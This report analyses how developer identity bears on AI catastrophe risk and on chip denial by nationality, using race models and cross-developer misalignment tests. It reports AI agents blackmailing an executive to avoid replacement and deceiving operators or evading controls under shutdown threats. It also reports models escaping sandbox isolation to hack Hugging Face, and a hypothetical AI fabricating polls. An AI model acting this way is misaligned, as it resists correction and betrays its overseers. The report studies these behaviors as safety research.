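# Which AI catastrophes depend on who trains the model, and what that means for denying chips by nationality

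## The four types of catastrophe and what developer identity means

Companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, on thousands of specialized chips that only a few firms can design or make. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. Supporters of the restrictions give military and commercial reasons, and many also argue on safety grounds that a frontier model would be more dangerous if a Chinese company trained it than if an American one did. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, objects to selling the Chinese Communist Party "the tools with which to build an AI totalitarian state".

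Amodei's objection concerns what a government might do with a model it controls. It does not obviously apply to a model nobody controls, or to a terrorist who rents a model from a foreign company. The safety reason works only if the developer's identity changes the odds of disaster. It may change them a lot for some disasters and hardly at all for others.

### Four types

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical AI system that helps plan a new city. Without being asked, the system settles on one layout for every neighborhood, fabricates polls showing public support for that layout, and hides the complaints. In the catastrophic version, the model is capable enough to keep people from correcting it or switching it off.

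Misuse means that a person or group uses an obedient model to cause destruction. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. Amodei worries about a similar group with a contagious weapon. He argues that at present people who want to release a plague rarely have the skill to do it, because those with the skill usually have years of training, a career and a lot to lose. A model that guided an unskilled person through each step would remove that protection.

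An accident is harm that results from error, misconfiguration or failed procedure, without any person or the model aiming at it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward in a training run while cleaning up code. Overnight, a model meant to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text. That error did little harm, but the paper also describes a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that released anthrax in 1979 because of poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people.

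Researchers disagree about how much accidents matter. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that nuclear reactors still fail even though engineers understand them far better than neural networks. The two groups differ partly over what counts as an accident. Shah and colleagues count only short sequences of outputs whose consequences the system did not predict, while Hendrycks and colleagues include a company letting a dangerous model leak. The wider definition is more useful for comparing developers, because leaks depend on how a developer runs its security.

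Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. Autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei describes a government that uses AI to read its citizens' conversations, list everyone who disagrees with it, and command armed drones that carry out every order. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such a regime might survive its dictator's death, a time when earlier regimes were vulnerable.

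### Where the types blur

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a significant security incident". His phrase suggests an accident caused by poorly built isolation, while "went rogue" in the headline suggests misalignment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an August 2026 news story about the company's technical report, OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security.

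Shah and colleagues classify a harm as misalignment if the reason for it lies in the model or its training, and as a mistake if the reason lies in circumstances that nobody had told the model about. By this test, the agents' break-out looks like misalignment, and the weak isolation is a separate human error. Another company with better procedures would have fixed the isolation. But if common training methods produced the behavior, a company that trains the same way should expect something similar, and better procedures would only help contain it.

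A state attack can be just as hard to classify. A government that uses a model to attack another country's power grid commits misuse if it wants destruction, and makes a bid for power if it wants to disarm a rival and dictate terms afterwards. Outsiders may not know its aim for some time. The DeepMind paper's definition of misuse covers only harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so it leaves out an attack by a state that built the model itself. That boundary is sensible for a company designing its own safeguards, but it would exclude a central worry for chip policy, that the developer or its government is the attacker. For chip policy, "misuse" therefore has to cover developers too.

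Negligence falls somewhere between accident and misuse, as a commenter observes in the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a real example, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Nobody wanted a death, so the crash counts as an accident, but competition contributed to it.

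Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue from cases like this that, in many situations, changing one actor's behavior would leave the risk about the same, because the pressure comes from the situation and the next actor would face it too. In AI, competition between developers creates this pressure, and the resulting change in risk for all of them is called the race effect. It can make any of the four types of catastrophe more likely. To the extent that competition drives the danger, replacing one developer with another does little to reduce it.

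### Two other ways of sorting the risks

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic risk into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Amodei has five categories, but the last two, economic disruption and indirect effects, fall outside the four types above. The rest correspond roughly as follows.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Rogue AIs | Autonomy risks |
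| Misuse | Malicious use ("bottom-up") | Misuse for destruction |
| Accident | Organizational risks | No separate category |
| Power concentration | Malicious use ("top-down") | Misuse for seizing power |
| Race effect | AI race | No separate category |

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophes by cause, so a terrorist and a dictator land in the same category because both intend the harm. That is reasonable for a general overview but doesn't suit a comparison of developers, since the terrorist will usually be using somebody else's model, while the dictator may be able to give the developer orders. Amodei separates the two, but his list has no place for plain accidents, where a developer's competence might matter most.

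### Three parts of developer identity

"Who trains the model" covers the developer's intentions, its safety practice and the political system it answers to. These can vary separately, and they affect the risk of different types of catastrophe.

Intentions are what the people in control want the model for. They directly affect the risk of power concentration, but they directly affect the risk of misuse only when the developer is the attacker. They affect the risk of misalignment much less, since a misaligned model by definition has aims its developer did not intend. A worried developer may spend more on prevention, but any reduction in risk then comes from the prevention rather than the intentions.

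Safety practice covers testing, monitoring, protection against theft, and safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make a model refuse harmful requests. It most clearly affects the risk of accidents and of misuse by outsiders. Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with bioweapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. A competitor can save that money by leaving such filters out. Safety practice also includes deciding whether to release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. After a release, users can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters, and they can often train it to stop refusing.

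It is much less clear whether safety practice makes a large difference to misalignment. Amodei points out that AI companies share training and alignment techniques, and that these techniques may fail at many of them at once. If they do, a careful developer and a careless one could end up with similarly misaligned models, and would differ mainly in how well they notice and contain the problem.

Reducing the risk of one type of catastrophe can increase the risk of another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what people want will also help people who want to do terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Even so, a developer's record on misalignment can't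 be used to judge its record on the other types. A government with bad aims and excellent alignment researchers might be the most dangerous developer for power concentration.

The political system consists of the government that can command the developer and whatever courts, legislatures and press can restrain that government. Its most direct effect is on power concentration. Amodei's ranking of the actors who worry him, which puts the Chinese Communist Party first, concerns only the seizure of power. The political system should matter less for terrorism because, as he remarks, even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. It could affect accidents through regulation and disclosure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite accidents in both the Soviet Union (Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk) and the United States (the Challenger explosion and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island). These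 four chosen examples show that neither system was immune, but they cannot establish how often accidents happen under each.

The location of a company's headquarters is decent evidence about the political system it operates under, but weaker evidence about its safety practice and weaker still about what its leaders want.

### The actor gap

For each type of catastrophe, the actor gap is the difference in its probability when one developer rather than another trains the model. The comparison assumes equally capable models, so that the gap reflects the developer's identity and not the model's capability.

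Calling one developer "five times as dangerous" as another can mislead, because a ratio doesn't show how much risk would be removed by replacing one with the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's model has a 10% chance of catastrophic misalignment and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, while a careless developer's model has a 12% chance and a 0.5% chance. The careless developer's model is 5 times as likely to cause an accident and only 1.2 times as likely to be misaligned. But replacing the careless developer with the careful one removes 2 percentage points of misalignment risk and only 0.4 points of accident risk. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the misalignment gap matters five times as much.

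The absolute figures also show how much risk remains after the replacement, which in the misalignment case is ten of the original twelve points. They let us compare the reduction with any risk the policy adds. If denying chips to the careless developer intensified the race and added one point to the careful developer's misalignment risk, that would halve the two-point reduction. A full calculation would also weight each gap by the size of the harm.

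### Being first and merely having the model

The actor gap compares two developers one at a time, but several may build capable models. Some harms, which this report calls first-builder harms, depend on who does so first. Amodei's main example is a runaway lead. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the leading country may get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and it could then dominate the rest. For harms like this, delaying one developer by even a year or two could decide the outcome.

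Other harms can come from anyone who has a capable model, whether they were the first to get one or the tenth. A biological attack is the clearest case. Amodei writes that the motive for one may be extremely rare, but "it only has to materialize once". Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many research groups could release a dangerous model, the least cautious group may decide for everyone whether it is released.

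For any-holder harms, suppose ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and removing any one company lowers it to about 8.6%. Since removing any of the ten would help equally, this benefit is no argument for choosing by nationality. If the tenth company instead had a 10% chance, the total would be about 17.8%, and removing that company would lower it to about 8.6%, a larger drop that does depend on which company is removed.

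Accidents and misuse by outsiders are mostly harms that could come from any holder of a capable model. Power concentration depends only partly on who is ahead. A country needs a lead to dominate others, but Amodei notes that even in a balance of power, each government could still use its own AI to repress its own population. The risk from misalignment may or may not depend on who builds first. If the first sufficiently capable model could take control, it matters who builds that model. If people can contain the early models, every later model is another chance of failure, whoever builds it. Delay does less against harms that any holder could cause than against harms that depend on who builds first. It postpones the harms that any holder could cause, which helps mainly if defenses improve in the meantime.

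### Chips as a point of control

Policymakers focus on chips because the other ingredients of a frontier model, such as data, algorithms and trained models, are easy to copy and therefore hard to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four distinctive properties of computing hardware: large clusters are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, outsiders can measure the quantity of computing power, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools "the single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. Chip denial by nationality means refusing a company advanced chips, or remote use of them, because of where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A government could instead set conditions on conduct, for example by allowing sales only to developers that pass a security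 audit. Both approaches have limits, and the paper names several: better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability needs, some narrow but dangerous models need little of it, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply.

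## What race models and arguments say about who builds first

Misalignment is the catastrophe hardest to connect to a developer's nationality, because developers who share training methods may have the same failures. Many people who accept this still want American companies to build the most capable models first, because a comfortable lead would give them time to make those models safe. Mathematical models of races support part of that argument, but they also suggest that fear of a rival can make everyone's AI more dangerous, including the leader's.

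### Similar methods, similar failures

Chinese developers have borrowed heavily from American ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as the American Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model to reproduce its abilities. Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that a distilled model also tends to share the original's mannerisms. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic mention the borrowing to explain how Chinese companies keep up, but it also suggests that the two countries' models may go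 wrong in similar ways.

A developer's good intentions don't help much if its methods fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarizes the technical worry about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. The developer has to specify the right goals, and even then the trained system may fail to represent them accurately. A sufficiently intelligent system might also seek power because power helps achieve a wide range of goals. None of these problems depends on whether the developer answers to a democratic government or a ruling party.

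Amodei (2026) disagrees with the fatalistic version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...". He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. These choices probably matter. But no developer can train more carefully than existing methods allow, and inspecting a model or holding it back takes time. An American company in a hurry might skip an inspection that a Chinese company with a year to spare would do. So even on Amodei's view, much depends on how much time the developer has.

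### A lead as time for safety work

Amodei explained his support for export controls to ChinaTalk soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He argued that if the United States and China are nearly even, both will keep pushing because the technology has so much economic and military value, and anyone who proposes a safety law in the United States will be told that China would jump ahead. If the United States is two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead on safety and still be in front. He called this his best guess and allowed that it might prove futile. He also thought a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible.

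A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. But speeding up uses the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei thinks export controls ease this trade-off, which is why someone worried about misalignment might favor them without favoring a race.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar case, assuming an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems automate AI research and capabilities leap forward within months. He wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment or by giving a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research. A two-month lead would leave no margin for this. He has little faith in treaties, because if a few months' advantage is decisive, each side will be tempted to cheat and expect the other to do the same. He would wait until it was clear that the United States would win,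 then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting rules against proliferation.

Anthropic wants an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months, which it says the United States may be able to lock in by 2028 if it closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. With a smaller lead, it argues, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. The company competes with the developers it wants to restrain, so it would profit from the policy, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

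The argument applies to any leader, since a Chinese company two years ahead would have as much time for safety work as an American one. Preferring an American lead requires a further premise, either that American developers would use the time better or that Chinese dominance would be worse in some other way. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hold the second view, but it concerns power concentration, not misalignment.

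The lead belongs to a country, but companies mostly decide how to use it, because they make most of the decisions about training and release. An American company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another American company. Amodei's answer to ChinaTalk was that a single law can bind all the American companies, which is true, but such a law would have to be passed first. In September 2026, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to slow down the improvement of their models. According to The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided that the slowdown doesn't let Beijing overtake. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Donald Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins", a view that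 gives him little reason to use a lead for caution.

A deal from a position of strength may also be hard to get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Aschenbrenner assumes that China would have to negotiate if it were certain of losing, but it might instead keep trying to catch up or try to sabotage the winner.

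### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of these pressures. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

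µ measures how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting. At µ = 1, the largest possible difference in capability between teams equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When µ is much larger, capability determines who wins, and teams gain little by taking risks.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is the team's enmity toward its rivals, so a team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

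Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all teams start with the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because the difference between the two payoffs is e and the AI is safe with probability s. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

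s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if this formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two teams compete, with the importance of capability relative to safety set at µ = 1 and enmity between the teams at e = 1. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, each team chooses s = 1, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The paper also solves the model for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where everyone knows everyone's. It plots the results for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. At µ = 1 its formulas give these chances of disaster:

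| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity increases the danger in every column. More teams usually increase it too, since each team is less likely to win without cutting corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a recent model with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety toward speed. This favors chip denial if denial takes a competitor out of the race. The exception is private information with a high µ, where more teams reduce the danger because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams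 and about 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams with no information are always at least as safe as teams with some. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a strong reason to cut corners. Without information, it can only respond to the average case.

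### Enmity and the size of the lead

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team, again with a maximum of 1. This is the argument for a lead in its simplest form. A larger lead makes the winner safer, and more enmity makes it less safe.

The reason is the second team's incentive to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity (e) is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of a safe success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which has an expected value of 0.3. Overtaking gains it nothing, so it stays behind. If its enmity rises to 1, the leader's success is worth nothing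 to it, and it would accept almost any risk to overtake. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

The paper assumes equal enmity on both sides, but this calculation uses only the follower's. As long as the leader would rather win than give way, its safety depends on how much the follower fears the leader's victory. So if the United States is ahead, the relevant fear is China's. Chip denial increases the lead, Δ, but it may also increase this fear. If it doubled both, the risk would not change. If the lead grew from 0.4 to 0.5 while the follower's enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 37.5%.

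Nobody has measured the effect of chip controls on Chinese enmity, but there are hints that the rhetoric around them matters. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing even Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep American hegemony and exclude China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely, so in the model's terms he wants a larger Δ without a larger e.

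Beliefs about developer identity also enter the model through enmity (e). Somebody who thinks a Chinese success would end in worldwide dictatorship will set e close to 1, and may be right to. But that belief makes the race more dangerous whether or not it is true, because teams act on what they believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race.

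The result can be bad even by the standards of teams that hate their rivals. With two teams, no information, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but would always succeed, for a payoff of 0.5. Cutting corners therefore halves each team's expected payoff without improving its chance of winning. A large actor gap in power concentration can thus raise the misalignment risk for everyone, even if the actor gap in misalignment is zero.

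This isn't conclusive evidence against denying chips, because teams in the model can act on their enmity only by cutting their own safety. A government could instead act on it by denying chips, and could in principle require its own companies to take more care at the same time.

### When developers can slow down

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk continues during a pause for as long as capabilities are above the threshold.

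When the risk is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium, but a lasting joint pause is not. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does) can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. For two firms tied at the threshold, pacing forever is at least as good as racing forever if the yearly hazard from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. For example, if α − β is 0.2 a year and safety advances at half the top speed (both invented numbers), pacing is at least as good as racing once the hazard reaches 10% a year.

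Fudenberg and Koh give some support to the argument for a lead. When firms pace, the leader goes a chosen distance past the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. It does this purely to protect its profits, and the follower keeps racing throughout. But the leader pauses only if the hazard is high enough. A company or government that considers the hazard small would presumably not pause, so a lead improves safety only if the leader already takes the danger seriously.

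The two papers seem to disagree about whether information about rivals makes a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, but they assume that each team chooses once and can't react, so it can use information only to decide when to gamble. When teams can watch each other and adjust, each can hold back knowing it would notice the other pulling ahead. Real developers can adjust, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide, and it supports inspections and openness over secrecy.

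### What the race models cannot show

These models all assume that the developer's identity is unimportant for misalignment, so they can't show that it is. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* differ only in capability, and the same level of precautions gives every team the same risk. If Chinese developers were worse at turning precautions into safety, the model would not capture that difference.

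The model also assumes that full precautions (s = 1) remove all risk. A developer without rivals would take them, so all the danger in the model comes from racing. People who think that current alignment methods might fail even when used carefully would add a risk that remains at s = 1. A lead then helps only if somebody finds better methods in the extra time. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that some safety work makes an AI more useful and so wouldn't slow a team down, and pointed out that the model has no government regulator.

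The model ends the race when one team wins, so it covers only first-builder harms. The percentages in the table show which way the risk moves when one number changes. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of µ, e or the hazard rate.

People don't always play the equilibrium strategy, either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which companies repeatedly choose between a safe move that advances them by 1 and an unsafe move that advances them by 1.5 but raises their chance of losing everything. Human players chose more varied strategies than language models did in the same game, and the language models tended toward extremes. If people differ this much in a simple game, a formula for the average rational player is a poor guide to what a particular company or head of state will do.

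### The Manhattan Trap

The strategic argument for a lead usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and also assume that governments are rational and well informed. They argue that if both assumptions hold, a race is self-defeating.

Their central argument is about speed. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or could see the danger coming and intervene. A decisive advantage therefore requires a very rapid leap, which could happen if AI systems take over AI research. But developers are also most likely to lose control during a rapid leap, since methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working and there is little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing resources away from control research. So being first matters most in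 the cases where the winner is least likely to control what it has built. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

The argument is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's summary. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show only that it is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it does not, yet they conclude that the probability is high. An increase from 1% to 3% would fit the argument equally well, and many governments would accept a 3% risk to avoid domination by a rival.

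A country could also gain a decisive advantage gradually. Katzke and Futerman concede this but think it unlikely, because rivals would see the result coming and because gradual advances spread across borders. Chip denial aims to stop that spread. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power compounds, since more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms. If that is right, a leader might pull away slowly enough to do its safety work along the way. But rivals that could see themselves losing would still have years to respond.

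That matters because Katzke and Futerman also expect a rival to consider attacking. A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent might strike data centers or chip factories before the project is finished. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this: China doesn't understand what is at stake, or the United States hides its progress, or the race is so close that China thinks it can win. If China doesn't understand, there is no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a project of that size. And a close race leaves no time for safety, which was the reason for wanting a lead. Aschenbrenner also fears last-ditch sabotage, and his deal is partly meant to prevent it. (The paper's third danger, that the few people in control of a superintelligence could overthrow their own democracy, concerns power concentration.)

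Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint. They see a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. Many supporters of racing instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, but the printed table swaps these two payoffs. With the text's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

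That low threshold comes from the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would be one in two, and if it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. The payoff depends on how likely the lone racer is to keep control and how much it values domination, and the paper estimates neither. Katzke and Futerman have a reasonable answer to Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating. They argue that training a superintelligence would need enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and that imperfect inspection can be enough if both sides want restraint strongly enough. They admit this could change if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large data centers unnecessary.

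Another example in the paper shows how a race can raise the risk of losing control. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If we extend the example by assuming that a Chinese developer would also have a 10% chance of losing control, waiting carries a 2% risk of loss of control and an 18% risk of Chinese domination. Building removes the 18% risk but makes loss of control five times as likely. It would reduce the risk of loss of control only if the Chinese developer had more than a 50% chance of losing control.

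Now suppose chip denial cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 8%. Waiting would become safer than racing, even for a government that cares only about its own security. Denial can therefore reduce the pressure to race, as long as the government responds by waiting and the rival doesn't start a crash program or attack.

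## Tests of how models from different developers behave on their own

The race models assume that equal precautions bring equal risk, whoever takes them. Experimenters can partly test this by putting AI models from several developers in the same situation and recording what each does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. These tests have found big differences between companies but no consistent difference between American and Chinese companies, although few tests included enough Chinese models to detect one.

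### The blackmail scenario

The best-known test of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1. The models worked as agents that could act through tools such as an email account. In the main scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company read that an executive planned to replace it within hours. Other messages revealed that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested using this information, and the researchers recorded how often the model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

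A chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced shows how often five models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, did so in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. DeepSeek-R1 is the only Chinese model on the chart, and the one-point gap between it and the two American models at 80% is no real difference. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports rates of 65% to 96% for leading models from the major companies.

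Critics objected that the scenario was artificial. Anthropic set it up so that harmful behavior was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal, whereas a real assistant can usually complain, ask somebody else or simply fail. Proof of an affair appearing next to a notice of replacement is also an unlikely coincidence, and a model might treat it as a cue that it is in a story where blackmail comes next. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived" and criticizes the immediate time pressure.

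These objections are good reasons not to expect blackmail in 80% of real offices. They weaken the comparison between developers less, because every model faced the same contrived situation. The comparison would still be less reliable if some models were better than others at recognizing that the situation was fictional.

### A more ordinary working day

Zhang and colleagues built 35 quieter scenarios, covering five kinds of threat in each of seven industries. The agent gets an inbox with two or three easy tasks. While doing them, it finds a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, change its goals or cut its access to data. It also finds an opportunity for misconduct, such as deceiving its operators or getting around a control. The emails and tools reveal both indirectly, and there is no deadline.

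The researchers ran each of ten models through every scenario 25 times, for 875 runs per model. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, judged whether the agent had misbehaved. A human expert labeled 105 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the expert and the judge agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers also removed the threat, the opportunity or both, to see which mattered. The rates of misconduct, in percent, were as follows.

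| Model | Developer | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.1 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 54.6 | 35.1 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.3 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 33.1 | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 18.5 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 14.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 12.5 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
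| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than every OpenAI and Anthropic model and better than every Google and xAI model. The nine American models average 23%, which is 10 points below DeepSeek-R1, but they include four OpenAI models and only one from xAI. Averaging within each company first, and then across the four companies, raises the American figure to 28% and cuts the gap to about 5 points. The gap is weak evidence of a national difference, because it rests on one Chinese model and roughly halves when the averaging method changes.

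The spread within OpenAI alone is at least as large. Its four models range over 14 points, with the smaller GPT-5.4 models doing worse than the full-sized one. The biggest differences are between American companies. Google's two models average 58% and Anthropic's just under 4%. So who trains the model seems to matter a great deal for this sort of behavior, but the company's nationality is a poor predictor of it.

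DeepSeek-R1, first released in January 2025, was also the oldest model in the test. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. The rate fell from 12.5% to 4.2% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% to 0.2% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A current DeepSeek model might therefore have done better than R1. Age doesn't explain all the differences, though, because both Google models are newer than R1 and did much worse.

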